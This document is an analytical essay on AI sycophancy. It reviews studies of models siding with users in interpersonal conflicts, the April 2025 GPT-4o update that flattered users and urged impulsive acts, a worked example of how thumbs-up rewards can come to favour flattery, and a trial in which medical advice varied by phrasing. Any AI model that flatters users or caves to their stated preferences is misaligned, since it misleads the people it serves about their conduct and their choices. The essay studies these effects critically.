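Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may enjoy hearing that they were right, even when they should apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often AI models give this reassurance, using 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models tested said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

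Two experiments then tested how this affects people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a response that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The work appeared in *Science* in 2026, and the 2025 preprint reports these differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses.

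| Effect of the sycophantic response | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

This is close to the ideal design, since it measures approval and willingness to repair in the same people, and the two move in opposite directions. A developer who trained on these ratings would make the model more sycophantic.

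It is less clear that willingness to repair measures benefit to the user. In the imagined conflicts, most readers of the original post thought the person was in the wrong, so an apology was probably a good idea. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. The comparison model had instructions to call the person's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the 10% difference may therefore come from that model persuading people to make apologies they didn't owe. The researchers also asked about intentions right after the chat and did not check whether anyone apologised.

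*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, in a study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Blame and perspective-taking are not the same as willingness to apologise, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding. But it suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on what the sycophantic assistant is compared with.

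### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these experiments. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

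People found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and felt that it understood them better. But those who used it were less satisfied with their real social interactions over the three weeks, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much time they spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or their emotional well-being.

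This experiment measured approval and a plausible part of benefit in the same people, against a fair comparison, and found a gap between the two. The difference was small, at 0.19 points or about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it appeared in an exploratory measure. The researchers favour the explanation that people judged their friends and family against an assistant that always seemed to understand. If so, the loss could grow with longer use or fade as the novelty wears off, and three weeks is too short to tell which.

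Another of their experiments measured only what people choose. Five hundred people had short conversations with all three kinds of assistant, without labels and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant got 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

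This suggests that, as with the false answer to the television shopper, a developer who optimised a model strongly for the majority's choice could make the sycophantic style almost universal, even though 45% of people preferred another style. It doesn't show that anyone chose badly.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

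OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

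A small calculation shows how a signal that is harmless at a low weight can change the outcome. Suppose the main signal gives honest criticism of the novelist's weak draft a score of 1 and flattery 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal 1 − w, then

honest criticism scores 1 − 0.8w

flattery scores 0.4 + 0.5w.

Training favours flattery when the weight w exceeds 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Below that, it favours honest criticism, and nobody would notice a problem with the thumbs data.

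OpenAI's checks before the release failed for much the same reason as the training. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI still released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

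The episode is strong evidence that a developer can optimise for approval and get a model it considers worse for users. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the model did, because OpenAI published no measurements of how users fared. The account also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent information.

Newer models vary widely in how easily they give in to a user's stated preference. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again after stating the opposite preference. The models reversed their verdicts in 5% to 56% of responses, and more capable models did so less often. Not every reversal is a fault, because the questions had no correct answer and a user's preference is relevant to whether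 a choice is good for that user. The models reversed most often on education, relationships and work, where the user's preference is most plausibly relevant, and least often on the environment.

### Benefit measured without approval

Two large experiments measured whether assistants benefit people, but did not compare the benefit with what people think of the assistants. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

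| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did significantly better at naming conditions than the people who used a model, with 1.76 times the odds of success. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Much of the loss happened during the conversation. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about 66–73% of conversations, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and users were poor at picking out the right ones. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

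The trial used models from 2024 and participants who were not ill, so it is weak evidence of how well today's assistants advise patients. Its more general relevance is to preference data, where an annotator who sees the full description of a case and a model's answer may correctly judge the answer to be good. But expected utility also depends on what the user does, and a user may leave out an important symptom or ignore the right suggestion.

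Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patients. These simulated users identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they found different cases easy than people did. Estimates of benefit based on simulated users may therefore not hold for real ones. The trial doesn't show that people preferred the less useful answers, because it didn't compare their ratings of different answers with what they did after reading them.

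In the other experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and felt they had more social support. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or time spent working. Some participants said they had asked family, friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work.

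Several facts call for caution about the size and cause of the effect. Participants knew which group they were in. All of them had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample excludes the people who value it most. In the two-week group, 86% finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, although correcting for this gave similar results. People who used AI for more time each day didn't benefit more from stopping, but people who had been using ChatGPT for longer did. Two weeks after the experiment, the groups still differed in loneliness, although among participants who shared their usage records, ChatGPT use did not differ significantly. People may have formed new social habits, or something other than the absence of AI may have made them feel better.

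If the effect is real, preference labels could hardly detect it. If someone asks the assistant for a recipe instead of calling their sister, the assistant's recipe may be better than the sister's, and an annotator would be right to say so, but the person still misses the call. That loss is the same whichever of two recipes the annotator prefers, so it can be found only by comparing use of the assistant with non-use. The experiment is therefore not evidence that preference labels rank responses in the wrong order. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT leaves people worse off overall, because working time doesn't measure how much they got done.

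### Where ratings follow benefit

Several of these studies also contain evidence that ratings are informative. Immediate ratings tracked utility for Liang and colleagues' hindsight-trained assistant, and players of Laidlaw and colleagues' building game gave higher ratings to the assistant that saved them work. The players could watch the house being built, so they had good information about what the assistant contributed.

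Morabito and colleagues found that experience corrected mistaken expectations to some extent. People told that their model was weak raised their ratings after using it, and people told that it was strong lowered theirs. They may have noticed the model's real ability, or the effect of the description may only have worn off. Ratings also had a weak, indirect link to the quality of people's work. People who did better work gained slightly more confidence (a correlation of 0.21), and people who gained confidence raised their ratings.

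Users can sometimes recognise flattery, too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied discussions on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested the model by giving it a business plan they knew was bad, or by presenting their own writing as someone else's. Others compared its answers with a rival model's. Many found constant praise irritating. This fits the finding that Naveed and Fain's agreeable versions were no more popular than the uninstructed model, though that model was already quite agreeable.

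User feedback was useful even in the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals that led it to withdraw the update within days. Negative feedback may be more reliable than positive feedback, because a user whose program crashes knows that the answer failed, while a user who likes an answer may not have found the mistake yet.

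The evidence suggests that approval follows benefit fairly well when users can see the result or check the answer themselves. Approval is a poor guide when the benefit depends on a fact users can't check, on time they don't measure accurately, or on what happens to a friendship later.

We still don't know how often each situation occurs. Researchers who study sycophancy have good reason to pick cases where agreement is likely to be bad advice, as both Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues did, but such cases may be unusual. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Far more concerned practical guidance, information and writing, where users can often check at least part of the answer. Averaged over all requests, approval and benefit could therefore match much more closely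 than in these experiments, unless the rare cases matter enough to dominate expected utility.

### Is enjoying agreement a benefit?

Another objection is that these studies define benefit too narrowly. If agreement makes people feel good, and feeling good is part of a good life, a response that earns approval by agreeing has done some good. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out affirming answers as emotional support, and they argue that developers should not try to eliminate sycophancy entirely. Other people in the same discussions said that the model's agreement had made their anxiety worse, or compared their need for its approval to an addiction. The study didn't measure anyone's health, so it doesn't show which experience is more common.

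The objection is strongest against the three-week experiment. The people who used the sycophantic assistant gained a little after each conversation and lost a little in their satisfaction with other people, but their overall emotional well-being was no different. If a good life consists of good experiences, it is unclear whether they were worse off. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself would give the loss more weight.

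Counting only the user's utility also weakens the case that Cheng and colleagues' participants were harmed, because much of the harm from a missing apology falls on the person who deserved it. The user may lose a friend over it, but the experiments did not last long enough to show this. However, participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one, and they seem to have enjoyed its agreement partly because they took it for an independent opinion. If they wanted an outside view of the quarrel, they didn't get one. An account of benefit based on informed preferences would give their enjoyment less weight.

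Other findings don't depend on how we value agreement. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how long their tasks took, even if they enjoyed working with AI. In Morabito and colleagues' study, people's ratings of a model's usefulness and intelligence partly reflected a misleading description. Many of Liang and colleagues' shoppers regretted their decision once they learned the outcome, however pleasant the conversation had been.
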